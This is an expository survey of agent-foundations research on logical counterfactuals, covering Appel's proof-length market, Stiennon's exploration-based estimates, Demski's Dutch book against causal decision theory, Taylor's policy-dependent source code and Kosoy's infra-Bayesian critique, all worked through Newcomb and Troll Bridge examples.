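Appel's follow-up, *Counterfactual induction algorithm sketch fixpoint proof*, describes the market. A search program goes through all proofs and records how quickly each finite list of sentences leads to a contradiction. When it has checked every proof of up to n lines from W and found no contradiction, it reports that W is free of contradictions to that length. If the search has found no contradiction in the Fermat world up to 5,000 lines, "1 = 2" has a ceiling of 10/5,000, or 0.002, even before anyone has refuted that world.

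Traders can bet against any sentence in any imagined world. The market works out what a trader might lose by finding the worst valuation that the known proof lengths allow. Standard methods can do this by minimising a linear quantity over a convex set. A trader that bets against "1 = 2" in the Fermat world when its price is too high makes money in every permitted valuation, even though that world is false. Unlike conditional contracts, these bets are never cancelled.

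The main theorem concerns a single day. If all the traders' bets are combined into one set of bets that varies continuously with the prices, then there are prices at which these bets earn nothing in any valuation that meets the second to fifth conditions.

1. Each list of prices leads to certain bets against certain sentences.
2. Given those bets, consider every permitted list of prices, and select the lists that make the total price of the sentences bet against as low as possible, counting each sentence once per share.
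3. By Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, some list of prices belongs to its own selection.
4. At those prices, no permitted assignment gives the same sentences a lower total. A bet gains only if the value is below the price, so the bets as a whole gain nothing.

This argument does not use proof lengths. They do affect the market over time, because traders that bet against sentences with short refutations become richer and can move later prices further.

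The proof also needs the market's prices to be monotone, meaning that a sentence can't have a higher price than another sentence that it implies by propositional logic. Every valuation is already monotone. Suppose A implies B, given W. Then "not A, or B" follows from W and has the value 1. By subadditivity, V(not A) + V(B) is at least 1. Since V(not A) is 1 − V(A), V(B) is at least V(A). Appel did not think that valuations had to be monotone, so *Counterfactual induction lemma 4* gives a longer argument that for every valuation there is a monotone one that is nowhere higher.

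Appel was fairly sure that some valuation always meets all five conditions, but could not show that subadditivity is compatible with the other four, and the later posts assume that it is. The method of the long lemma appears to prove it, at least for finitely many basic sentences at a time. The proof starts from the ceilings, which are subadditive because of the rule for counting lines, and lowers them as far as subadditivity and the fourth condition allow. Once no value can fall further, each sentence A must have a disjunction "A or B" whose value is exactly V(A) + V(B), which stops V(A) from falling. Another disjunction does the same for "A or B", and so on until the chain reaches a sentence that follows from W and has the value 1. The sentences added along the way cover every case that A leaves out, so V(not A) can't exceed 1 − V(A), and by subadditivity it can't be less.

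Appel left for later work the question of which properties of an ordinary inductor carry over to this one. The fixed-point theorem does not show that prices converge, or that they reflect patterns before proofs are available. Even if prices settle within the limits set by the proof lengths, those limits can be very wide. If neither a sentence nor its negation shortens the proof of a contradiction in W, any price from 0 to 1 may be acceptable.

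Narrow limits may be wrong, because Eisenstat's counterexample also applies to the market. Suppose his agent searches only for proofs up to some large length, and W contains the relevant axioms, the two programs and the claim that the agent takes action 1. Running the agent refutes W, but this takes a long time. Adding "the payoff is 10" to W gives a short contradiction, through the same backward reasoning from the action to the proof search. The price of "the payoff is 10" therefore has a ceiling near zero, and traders profit by betting against it. Adding the consistency of PA to W reverses the result, as in the revived conjecture, because "the payoff is 0" then contradicts the payoff rule in a few lines. The result therefore depends on which facts someone chooses to include in W.

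### Combining the beliefs of two days

Nisan Stiennon leaves the market unchanged and combines prices from an early day with prices from a late one. The motivating case is a Newcomb problem with a weak predictor. On day n, the agent takes either the closed box alone or both boxes. The closed box contains $1,000,000 × p, where p is the price of "the agent takes only the closed box" on day n − 1. The open box contains $1,000.

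In Demski's version, the agent explores unpredictably and so learns to take both boxes. Stiennon has the agent decide whether and how to explore on a much earlier day, k. By day n − 1, the market's prices reflect the result, and the predictor foresees which boxes the exploring agent will take. The agent then gets $1,000 if it explores by taking both boxes and $1,000,000 if it explores by taking only the closed box. If the agent uses the day-k expectations, conditional on exploring, to judge an action it is otherwise unlikely to take, it takes only the closed box and gets $1,000,000.

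But the agent then judges that action without using anything it has learned since day k. To see why this is a problem, suppose the agent gets a $1,000,000 bonus for taking both boxes when a certain coin lands heads. The coin is a sentence that is true exactly when its own price on day n − 1 is below 1/2, so nobody can predict it earlier, but the agent knows it by day n. The agent should take both boxes on heads and only the closed box on tails. If it does, p is 1/2, because the predictor doesn't know how the coin will land.

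On tails, the closed box alone is then worth $500,000. The day-k estimate for taking both boxes is $1,000 plus half of the bonus, or $501,000, because on day k the coin could still land heads. The agent would take both boxes and get no bonus, which contradicts the assumption that it behaves sensibly.

Stiennon's solution is to use day k's ignorance about the action together with day n's knowledge of the coin. Let Y be a variable that is independent of the action, judged by the day-k prices for exploration rounds. The estimate for an unlikely action is

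the sum, over the possible values of Y, of (day-k expected utility given exploration, the action and that value) × (day-n probability of that value).

With the coin as Y, the estimates become consistent with sensible behaviour.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Closed box only | $1,000,000 | $500,000 |
| Both boxes | $1,501,000 | $1,000 |

The figures for taking both boxes on heads and only the closed box on tails describe what the agent actually does. The other two figures come from exploration, where the predictor foresees the action. The agent averages $1,000,500, slightly more than it would get by always taking only the closed box.

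### Constructing the independent variable

Often the facts the agent has learned, X, are not independent of its action. Stiennon constructs a Y that by itself reveals nothing about the action but determines X once the action is known. Hiding the action in this way resembles differential privacy, where statistics about a group are published without revealing any one member's data.

Suppose that X is true in 80% of exploration rounds with action 1 and in 30% of those with action 2. The construction starts with the smallest of the four percentages, the 20% of rounds with action 1 where X is false. It then takes 20% of the rounds with action 2, for example from those where X is also false, and assigns both slices the first value of Y. It repeats this with the remaining rounds until none are left.

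| Value of Y | Probability under either action | X under action 1 | X under action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | false | false |
| Second | 30% | true | true |
| Third | 50% | true | false |

Each value of Y has the same probability under both actions, so Y is independent of the action. Each value also determines X under each action, so it works as a table of counterfactuals. An inductor can supply the random cuts using sentences that refer to their own prices.

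The problem is that the first slice could equally well have come from the rounds with action 2 where X is true. The values of Y would then have probabilities of 20%, 10% and 70%, and the first value would make X false under action 1 and true under action 2. Both versions agree with all the observed frequencies. But if the agent takes action 1 and X is false, the original version implies that X would also have been false under action 2, while the new one implies that it would have been true.

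Both versions are counterfactuals in the thin sense. When *Counterfactuals, thick and thin* appeared, nobody had formalised a thick concept that could be used to choose between them under logical uncertainty.

Stiennon's original criterion doesn't distinguish between them. It selects the Y that provides the most information about X to someone who already knows the action, and every Y from this construction provides all the information about X. In the bonus problem, this permits a costly choice of Y. Suppose Y records whether the coin matches the action, where heads matches taking both boxes and tails matches taking only the closed box. This Y is independent of the action because the coin is fair. But on tails, an agent about to take only the closed box would hold the match fixed and conclude that if it took both boxes, the coin would have landed heads. It would expect $1,001,000 from both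 boxes, take them, and receive no bonus.

Stiennon later flagged major flaws in the proposal. The examples and the theorem work only if Y provides as much information as possible about X to someone who does not know the action. This requirement rules out the bad choice, since the coin itself reveals everything about the coin and the match reveals nothing. In the numerical example, if the agent explores both actions equally often, the first version of Y provides about 0.49 bits about X and the second only 0.09. The corrected criterion keeps X as constant as possible across actions.

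Stiennon also conceded that the method depends heavily on the choice of X and that including many facts in X is not enough. The coin problem suggests why. If X records whether the coin matches the action instead of how the coin landed, the corrected criterion holds the match fixed and gives the disastrous answer again. So the method has a rule for what to hold fixed, but the rule depends on how someone describes the facts.

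### The comparison with constant agents

Stiennon's theorem compares the agent with constant agents, which take the same action whatever they know. It applies when an efficient program can compute the utility from the action, earlier prices of the agent's actions, and coins like the one above. For such problems, there is a logical inductor with which the agent does at least as well as any constant agent, up to an error that shrinks to zero.

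For each day n, the theorem requires an early day k, an exploration rate, a threshold below which an action counts as unlikely, and the variable Y. Day k must come before the day of the weakest predictor in the problem. The theorem shows only that a suitable inductor exists. The proof, which Stiennon only sketches, adds a rich trader that bets every day on the agent taking the best constant action. If the market gives that action a high probability, the estimates favour it and the agent takes it, so the trader wins its bets and stays rich. Garrabrant used a similar trader to keep an agent making the worse choice, so the agent's behaviour depends heavily on which inductor it has.

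Constant agents are also a modest standard. In the bonus problem, the best one gets $1,000,000 by always taking only the closed box, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent responds to the coin.

The more detailed version of the formula also has a problem because it takes the day-n probability of Y conditional on exploration. By day n, the agent knows whether it is exploring, and on most days it isn't. On those days, the formula conditions on a refuted claim, which the method was meant to avoid. The version given above omits that condition, so it does not have this problem.

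Stiennon wanted traders inside the inductor to work out what Y should be, and didn't want to give the agent the best value of k. The method resembles Demski's policy selection, since one can view the agent as choosing a program on day k and running it on day n, but here the program is always the same comparison of estimates.

### The $10 that nobody takes

The choice between $5 and $10 shows what each method must rely on. Suppose the agent has taken the $5 every day so far, and a rich trader keeps the estimate for the $10 near zero.

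This can continue forever under Benson-Tilsen's scheme. The trader's bets about the $10 never count, and the agent escapes only if the traders that value the $10 correctly happened to start with enough money.

Appel's market corrects the estimate without anyone first having to take the $10. Let W contain the payoff rule, the agent's program and the claim that the agent takes the $10. If the program takes a million lines to trace, W has no contradiction shorter than that, unless there is some shortcut. Adding "the agent receives less than $10" to W produces a contradiction with the payoff rule in perhaps ten lines, so this sentence has a value of at most 0.00001. The rich trader is betting against the $10 payoff, whose shares are worth almost a dollar each, and it loses nearly a dollar on every share. The estimate rises to about $10, and the agent takes the $10.

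This depends on the agent being hard to trace. Suppose an observer asks the same question about a simple program that returns "$5", where W leads to a contradiction in 12 lines. The probability of "receives less than $10" can then be as high as 10/12, so the $10 payoff is guaranteed a probability of only 1/6. The estimate could be as low as $1.67, which would make the $5 look better.

Stiennon's agent learns what the $10 is worth by exploring. If it explores on 1% of days and divides those days equally between the two options, the rich trader loses money whenever the agent takes the $10, and the estimate approaches $10. The payoff depends only on the action, so there are no other facts to hold fixed and nobody has to construct Y. In the long run, exploration costs the agent an average of 2.5 cents a day, because it takes the $5 on one day in 200. Appel's agent avoids that cost, but only because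 someone wrote the payoff rule into W. If nobody knows the rule and the agent has to discover it, the proof lengths impose no useful limit on the estimate.

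## Counterfactuals as separate bets

Appel's proof lengths and Stiennon's independent variable both give answers that depend on which facts someone writes down. Demski came to think that this is to be expected, because there is no single correct logical counterfactual. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* he compares the problem to the invention of probability theory. The way to find the laws of probability was to require only that degrees of belief be consistent with each other, for example that the probabilities of A and "not A" add up to 1, without first asking for the objectively correct degree of belief in every situation. The subjective theory of counterfactuals takes the same approach. Reasonable agents may disagree about what would have happened, and the theorist looks for the few constraints that any reasonable set of counterfactual beliefs must meet.

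The view began with Eisenstat, who took Troll Bridge to show that agents need counterfactuals separate from their conditional probabilities. Demski resisted this for a long time because he couldn't see what would make one logical counterfactual right and another wrong. He changed his mind when he realised that Eisenstat didn't think logical counterfactuals needed anything to make them right or wrong.

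Demski sets aside counterfactuals in ordinary speech as an easier problem. He reads "if it had rained, we would not have come" as a conditional probability based on the speaker's earlier beliefs, from when it was still uncertain whether they would come. If no earlier beliefs will do, the speaker uses those of a reasonable bystander who doesn't know all the details. Demski doubts that this account directly helps an agent that has to choose.

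### A new kind of sentence

In the most permissive version of the theory, the inductor's language gains a basic sentence C(A|B), meaning that A would hold if B did. Traders buy and sell shares in it as they do with any other sentence. It obeys one axiom:

if C(A|B) and B are both true, then A is true.

An agent can therefore refute a counterfactual belief about an action only by taking that action. Here, a trader still owns its shares in C(A|B) after the agent has done something else, and those shares still have a price the next day. In Benson-Tilsen's scheme, by contrast, bets about untaken actions never enter the accounts.

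The agent takes whichever action these prices favour. It has no chicken rule. Because forced exploration eventually ends in disaster, the agent experiments only when it expects to gain more from the information in later rounds than it loses by experimenting now.

One could add further axioms, such as a requirement that exactly one of C(A|B) and C(not A|B) is true, so that the counterfactual prices given B form a sensible probability distribution. But Demski warns against adding much ordinary logic, since an agent that knows it won't take an action could then be unable to suppose that it does, which is the original problem.

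### Buying a certificate and selling it back

The permissive theory lets an agent take both boxes in Newcomb's problem even when the predictor is perfect. Demski uses a Dutch book to argue that this is a mistake, and that an agent's counterfactual expectations should equal its conditional ones.

Suppose the open box contains $1, and the closed box contains $10 if a perfect predictor expects the agent to take it alone. Just before deciding, the agent gives each choice a probability of 0.5. Its counterfactual expectations follow physical causation, and the choice can't physically change what is in the closed box. The closed box is then worth 0.5 × $10, so the agent expects $5 from one-boxing and $6 from two-boxing. Its conditional expectations are $10 for one-boxing and $1 for two-boxing, because the predictor is never wrong.

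A bookie now offers a certificate that pays $6 minus whatever the agent gets from the boxes if the agent two-boxes, and nothing if the agent one-boxes. The agent has not started to choose, so it values the certificate as it would any other bet, by conditional expectation. Given two-boxing, it expects $1 from the boxes and therefore $5 from the certificate. It gives two-boxing a probability of 0.5, so it values the certificate at $2.50 and buys it for $2.

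Then, as the agent decides, the bookie offers to buy the certificate back for $1. The agent now compares its four options using its counterfactual expectations.

| Option | Expected from the boxes | Expected from the certificate or its sale | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box and keep the certificate | $5 | $0 | $5 |
| One-box and sell | $5 | $1 | $6 |
| Two-box and keep the certificate | $6 | $6 − $6 = $0 | $6 |
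| Two-box and sell | $6 | $1 | $7 |

Selling looks $1 better to the agent whichever boxes it takes, so it sells the certificate back for $1 after paying $2 for it. If it had two-boxed and kept the certificate, it would have received $1 from the boxes and $5 from the bookie.

The general method works for any action with a positive probability p whose counterfactual expectation c differs from its conditional expectation e. If c is higher, the certificate pays c minus the agent's utility when the agent takes the action. If c is lower, it pays the agent's utility minus c. The certificate is worth p × |c − e| before the decision and nothing during it. The bookie can therefore sell it for a small amount and buy it back for half that.

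Demski published a first version of the argument as *Dutch-Booking CDT* and a more rigorous one in October 2020. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) reached a similar result in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*. They describe a single choice in which causal decision theory recommends an option that loses money on average, and extend it to a series of choices with a guaranteed loss.

### Whether the bookie plays fair

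The bookie needs only the two expectations and the probability of the action, all of which the agent has too. New information doesn't excuse the agent, because nothing happens between the two offers. Even if the agent did learn something, it should not have bought a certificate that it would want to sell back at a loss whatever it learned.

The argument also assumes that the offers change nothing else, including how likely the agent is to two-box after buying the certificate. One commenter objects that a bet about one's own action could easily change the action. Demski answers that the bookie can make the stakes a thousand times smaller, which leaves the loss certain but gives the agent almost no reason to act differently. He concedes that this isn't fully convincing, and that different laws of probability might apply to actions within an agent's control, though he doesn't know what those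 laws would be.

The proof depends most on the assumption that the action has a positive probability. In the example, the physical expectations favour two-boxing, so an agent that can foresee its own reasoning will become sure that it two-boxes. The closed box is then empty, and both kinds of expectation for two-boxing are $1. They differ only on one-boxing, which has probability zero, so the bookie has nothing to sell. A defender of causal decision theory can rely on this case, and Demski accepts that the proof doesn't apply to an agent that knows what it will do. He replies that real agents rarely know this, and that a logical inductor isn't certain which action its own prices will favour.

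The loss also shrinks as the action becomes less likely. If the agent two-boxed on only 1% of occasions and the two expectations still differed by $5, the certificate would be worth five cents. By the standard that Garrabrant and colleagues apply to logical inductors, small losses are tolerable as long as they don't add up without limit. Demski infers that a bounded agent might reasonably let the two expectations differ by more, and for longer, when it is unlikely to take the action. The argument is therefore weakest for unlikely actions, and those are the actions for which an agent most needs counterfactuals.

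Another commenter asked where the positive probability comes from. Suppose the agent picks a favourite action, and a random device occasionally overrides the choice. The certificate on the disfavoured action gets all its value from the overrides. When the agent sells the certificate and takes its favourite action, it gives up something that is worthless in that case, and it may still hold the certificate when the device overrides its choice, so it isn't certain to lose. Demski grants this about the agent but replies that causal decision theory is supposed to advise everybody, including agents that sometimes act at random, and that it would advise this one to sell the certificate in every case.

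In his first version, Demski was unsure how persuasive the result should be, because evidential agents can also have preferences that change over time. He later answered that those changes arise only when payoffs depend on what the agent would do in situations that don't occur, as in counterfactual mugging. When payoffs depend only on the actions taken, an evidential agent never wishes in advance that its later self would choose differently. A causal agent does in the ordinary Newcomb problem, where it would gladly commit beforehand to taking one box.

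Demski does not conclude that agents should use conditional expectations, because an agent that does refuses to cross the bridge in Troll Bridge. The Dutch book shows at most that counterfactual and conditional expectations should agree when the agent acts. Eisenstat, who had favoured something like the permissive theory, came to accept this.

### Why experience does not settle Newcomb's problem

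Demski tests whether experience would bring an agent's separate counterfactual bets into agreement with its conditional expectations. The test repeats the same Newcomb problem, with two hypotheses competing in the agent's market. Under the physical hypothesis, one-boxing is worth 10p and two-boxing is worth 10p + 1, where p is the probability that the agent one-boxes. Under the logical hypothesis, they are worth 10 and 1, whatever p is.

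When the agent is nearly sure what it will do, the two hypotheses give that action nearly the same value. With p close to zero, for example, both give two-boxing a value of about $1. They differ only on one-boxing, which doesn't happen, so there is little to learn. The informative rounds are those where the agent's long-term value for the two actions is nearly equal and traders can't predict which it will choose. At p = 0.5, the hypotheses give the actions the following values.

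| | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Physical hypothesis | $5 | $6 |
| Logical hypothesis | $10 | $1 |

Whichever action the agent takes, the logical hypothesis predicts the payoff correctly and the physical hypothesis is wrong by $5. It seems that traders who believe the physical hypothesis should soon be poor.

Suppose, though, that they start out rich enough to set the prices. A trader who believes the logical hypothesis buys a share of the payoff from one-boxing for $5 and sells a share of the payoff from two-boxing for $6. The agent one-boxes and receives $10. By the axiom, the first share is now worth $10, so the trader gains $5 on it. But the rich traders now know that the closed box was full, and they believe an agent that had taken both boxes would have received $11. The price of the second share therefore rises from $6 to $11, and the trader loses $5 on it.

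If the agent two-boxes instead, it receives $1, and the trader again breaks even. The trader gains $5 on the second share, whose price falls from $6 to $1. It loses $5 on the first share, whose price falls from $5 to $0 because the rich traders now bet that the closed box was empty and would have been empty even if the agent had one-boxed.

Betting on one action alone doesn't help the logical trader either. The one-boxing share starts at 10p dollars, then goes to $10 with probability p and to zero otherwise, so its average change is zero. The same is true of the two-boxing share. As long as the market's estimate of p is accurate, the logical trader has no profitable strategy at these prices. The physical hypothesis can survive any number of rounds, even though its predicted payoff was wrong for every action the agent took while p was 0.5.

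The result is different if the bet on the untaken action is cancelled, as in a conditional contract.

| The agent's action | Logical trader's result with separate bets | Logical trader's result with cancelled bets |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxes | +$5 on one-boxing, −$5 on two-boxing | +$5 on one-boxing, refund on two-boxing |
| Two-boxes | −$5 on one-boxing, +$5 on two-boxing | refund on one-boxing, +$5 on two-boxing |

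With cancelled bets, the logical trader gains $5 in every such round from the traders who believe the physical hypothesis. Those traders must eventually run out of money or change their bets.

Demski tried and failed to show that the physical hypothesis would lose, but he leaves open whether it can avoid losing indefinitely. One reader thought it would lose because the price of the untaken action might not change when the agent acts, which would leave the logical trader with its gain on the action taken. That could happen if nobody traded on what the action revealed. But the rich traders learn from the action whether the closed box was full, and they have enough money to move the price accordingly.

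Eisenstat once defended the agent's stubbornness. If an agent believes the physical hypothesis, it one-boxes only as an experiment, so all its successes with one-boxing come from experiments. It may suspect that the predictor rewards experiments and would leave the box empty if the agent one-boxed for the money. No experiment could refute that suspicion. Demski agrees that an agent with this suspicion can't learn better, but he doesn't think this justifies a learning rule under which the physical hypothesis always prevails. It seems unreasonable for a person to keep expecting more from two-boxing when her records show that one-boxing has paid $10 every time and two-boxing $1.

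### Agreement in fact and disagreement within a proof

Demski's own proposal falls between the permissive theory and plain conditional expectations. An agent's counterfactuals should come to match its conditional expectations in situations it actually meets, but need not match them inside a hypothetical argument. This allows an agent with separate estimates to cross the bridge in Troll Bridge, where its counterfactuals and conditional expectations would differ only if someone found a proof that never appears.

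What would keep them together the rest of the time is harder to say. The simplest idea is to require that the price of C(A|B) always equal the conditional price of A given B. Stalnaker once proposed something similar for ordinary conditionals, and a short calculation that Demski gives in the comments shows why it fails. Split the probability of C(A|B) according to whether A is true:

P(C(A|B)) = P(C(A|B) given A) × P(A) + P(C(A|B) given not A) × P(not A).

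If the requirement still holds after somebody learns whether A is true, the first factor is the probability of A given both A and B, which is 1, and the other is the probability of A given B and "not A", which is 0. The sum is then P(A), so every conditional probability equals the unconditional one. In the helper example, the probability that prg returns 2 given that helper returns 17 would have to be both 0.9 and 0.18. The two prices can still agree at the moment of a decision, which is all the Dutch book argument requires, but they can't keep agreeing after every possible new piece of information.

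Additional axioms might solve the problem if they made the logical hypothesis win in the repeated Newcomb problem without making counterfactuals follow every proof, but Demski doesn't propose any. His other idea is to return to cancelled bets with a different design. An ordinary conditional contract consists of separate shares, so a proof that crossing blows up the bridge makes one share worthless and lowers the conditional price of surviving. Demski imagines a contract that traders can't split into shares, which pays if the agent crosses and survives and refunds the buyer if the agent doesn't cross. A trader who sells this contract because of the proof makes no money until the agent crosses and the bridge blows up, so if that never happens, nothing forces the price down.

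Demski admits that this "sounds like a huge hack". It also breaks with tradition more than it first appears to. Some philosophers, among them Alan Hájek, treat conditional probability as basic so that it can make sense when the condition has probability zero, but they generally keep the usual ratio where it exists. Demski would let conditional probability differ from the ratio even where the ratio exists.

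Refunds also bring back the problem of Garrabrant's rich trader, which could keep betting that the $10 was worthless without losing money, because the agent never took the $10 and the bets were refunded. Demski therefore expects that an agent using indivisible contracts would still need the chicken rule. He thinks the agent could still cross the bridge, since it might do so because of a favourable price rather than the rule.

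For the theory with separate counterfactuals, Demski relies on the agent's curiosity. If the counterfactual estimate of an action stays far from the conditional one, an agent that cares enough about later rounds would benefit from finding out which is right. It should keep trying the action until the estimates converge. This would fail for a short-sighted agent or one that fears the action could do irreversible harm. Demski thinks such an agent is right not to experiment, and that its estimates may then differ indefinitely.

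A commenter doubted that any of this resolves Troll Bridge. For any system X that produces the counterfactuals, one can imagine a troll that blows up the bridge if X is inconsistent. If X supports roughly the same reasoning about the agent as arithmetic does, the same proof works with X in place of PA. If it doesn't, the commenter wanted to know which step of ordinary reasoning X leaves out, and why. Demski answers that X can be very weak, since the permissive theory imposes hardly any rules on it, but he calls the worry serious. A market that starts with no logic might learn from experience to trust logical reasoning and become vulnerable in the same way. Whether this happens could depend on how much money each trader had at the start.

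### What remains to be built

Demski wrote in 2021 that for about a year he had considered the problem of counterfactuals mostly settled, provided the mathematics worked out, but most of that mathematics did not yet exist. He had no axioms for the restricted theory and no working definition of the indivisible contract. He, Garrabrant and Eisenstat vaguely remembered someone working out such a contract for logical inductors, but they could not reconstruct it. He also had no theorem that an agent of either kind learns the true effects of its actions, and he expected one to need assumptions about irreversible harm and about how much of its own success the agent can observe.

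He also wanted a proof that the agent would choose to keep its decision theory if it could rewrite itself. He suspected that an agent using the permissive theory would not keep it, since it would want to change itself before meeting a good predictor. In 2025 he returned to this question with Hsia and Rapoport, but for agents that apparently have no logical uncertainty.

Readers have since asked in the comments whether anyone has tried the mathematics, but no one replied with a construction. One of these readers outlined a theory, and an agent using it was supposed to avoid the Dutch book, cross the bridge and cooperate with a copy of itself. The theory had no account of learning, and on reflection the reader thought that whether the agent one-boxes depends on how Newcomb's problem is formalised.

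Demski acknowledges that even a finished version would not address counterfactual mugging, because the agent isn't updateless. If counterfactual expectations should just match conditional ones, then the theory of counterfactuals does little to solve the harder decision problems. Solving them would instead require working out how an agent should use its counterfactuals.

### Different code instead of different logic

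Jessica Taylor would do without logical counterfactuals. *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* begins with a robot that learns its source code, A, and then takes action X although it felt free to take Y. Later it runs A and confirms that A returns X. To keep believing that it could have taken Y, it has to imagine a world in which A returns Y, and no such world is consistent.

Counterfactual nonrealism, the first of Taylor's alternatives, holds that there is no fact about what would have happened. While the robot was choosing, it was unsure of its action, so it could ask what followed from taking X or Y. Once it knows that it takes X, asking about Y is pointless. This view needs no impossible worlds, but Taylor objects that an observer with more computing power already knows what the robot will do, and so can't use the robot's conditionals to judge its choice. The view also has the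 problem of spurious counterfactuals, which arise when agents become sure of their action too soon. Taylor accepts that it probably needs the chicken rule, which leads to the Troll Bridge problem.

She came to prefer an alternative she calls policy-dependent source code. On this view, if the robot had taken Y, its code would have been some other program, B, instead of A, and it would have seen B when it looked. The supposition is now consistent, and a proof that A returns X doesn't contradict it, because the proof doesn't apply to B.

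Demski objects that the consistent worlds may be too strange to be a guide. Suppose that going left has paid 10 and going right 5 for many rounds. To evaluate going right, the agent has to imagine being a program that goes right anyway. One such program might contain an exception that makes it go right whenever it has done so in at most a tenth of the rounds so far. Worlds that produce such odd programs could be odd in other respects, and if one in ten of them is much richer than the actual world, some program of this kind will seem likely to do very well. The agent would then imitate it and go right about one round in ten, for no good reason. Demski admits he is guessing how such an agent would reason.

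Taylor replies that logical counterfactuals require an even stranger supposition, because the agent must imagine that a program which picks the best option, run correctly, picks the worse one. She finds it easier to imagine that the agent was never such a program. She grants that imagining other programs in this way makes an agent's action evidence about what sort of agent it is, as in Smoking Lesion. Demski found the idea more plausible after this exchange but still expected it to fail on his problem.

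A commenter proposed making the counterfactual less strange by keeping A as it is, except for a special instruction to return Y in this one situation. Taylor accepts this as one version of her view, but notes that a troll could regard a special instruction as a stupid reason for crossing. Different code also implies earlier differences, because if the robot runs B, its programmers wrote B. Taylor traces these differences back to different random events, initial conditions or laws of physics.

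Charlie Steiner suggests that nobody needs to follow the chain. In his view, an agent that asks what would happen if it took an action its code rules out is asking about a simplified model of the world. The model lumps the awkward facts together, so that in it the agent acts differently, its code returns a different output, and the programmers don't immediately see a bug. People seem to reason this way, and an agent that plans with good approximate models would do so without any theory of logical counterfactuals. A theorem about counterfactuals would then be about how to build such models.

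The suggestion fits ordinary practice well, but choosing a simplified model still involves choosing what to hold fixed. For the version of prg that computes the digit of π itself, one model might change only helper's output and another might change the digit, and we can't choose between them by how useful they are for prediction.

### Judging agents by results

Vanessa Kosoy questions the whole approach. She works on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of agents that hold sets of hypotheses and prepare for the worst case within each set. She wants a guarantee about such an agent's results, for instance that if one of its hypotheses is true, the agent will eventually achieve at least the result that hypothesis implies. In the comments on *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, she asks why anyone should care that a trader could exploit an agent's beliefs if no such trader exists in its environment.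 On her view, standards for belief should follow from what helps an agent achieve its goals.

The objection applies directly to the Dutch book argument, because the agent may never meet a bookie. Demski concedes that this is a weakness, and would welcome a link between betting arguments and practical success. He defends such arguments because they keep leading to properties that seem desirable for other reasons.

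Kosoy also asked for a case in which an infra-Bayesian agent would fail because it doesn't accept whatever its logic proves, but Demski had none. He finds it quite plausible that her agents would handle Troll Bridge by discarding any hypothesis that makes them do worse by keeping them off the bridge. He objects that they might succeed without showing where the reasoning in Troll Bridge goes wrong. This matters much more to someone who wants to understand counterfactuals than to someone who just wants an agent that crosses.

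To handle logical uncertainty, she would let the agent treat computations as another part of its environment that it can query and be unsure about. It could then learn about a slow program's output much as it learns about the weather. So far, efficient algorithms with such guarantees exist only for very limited sets of hypotheses, such as environments with few states, and she can only speculate about which richer sets would be manageable.
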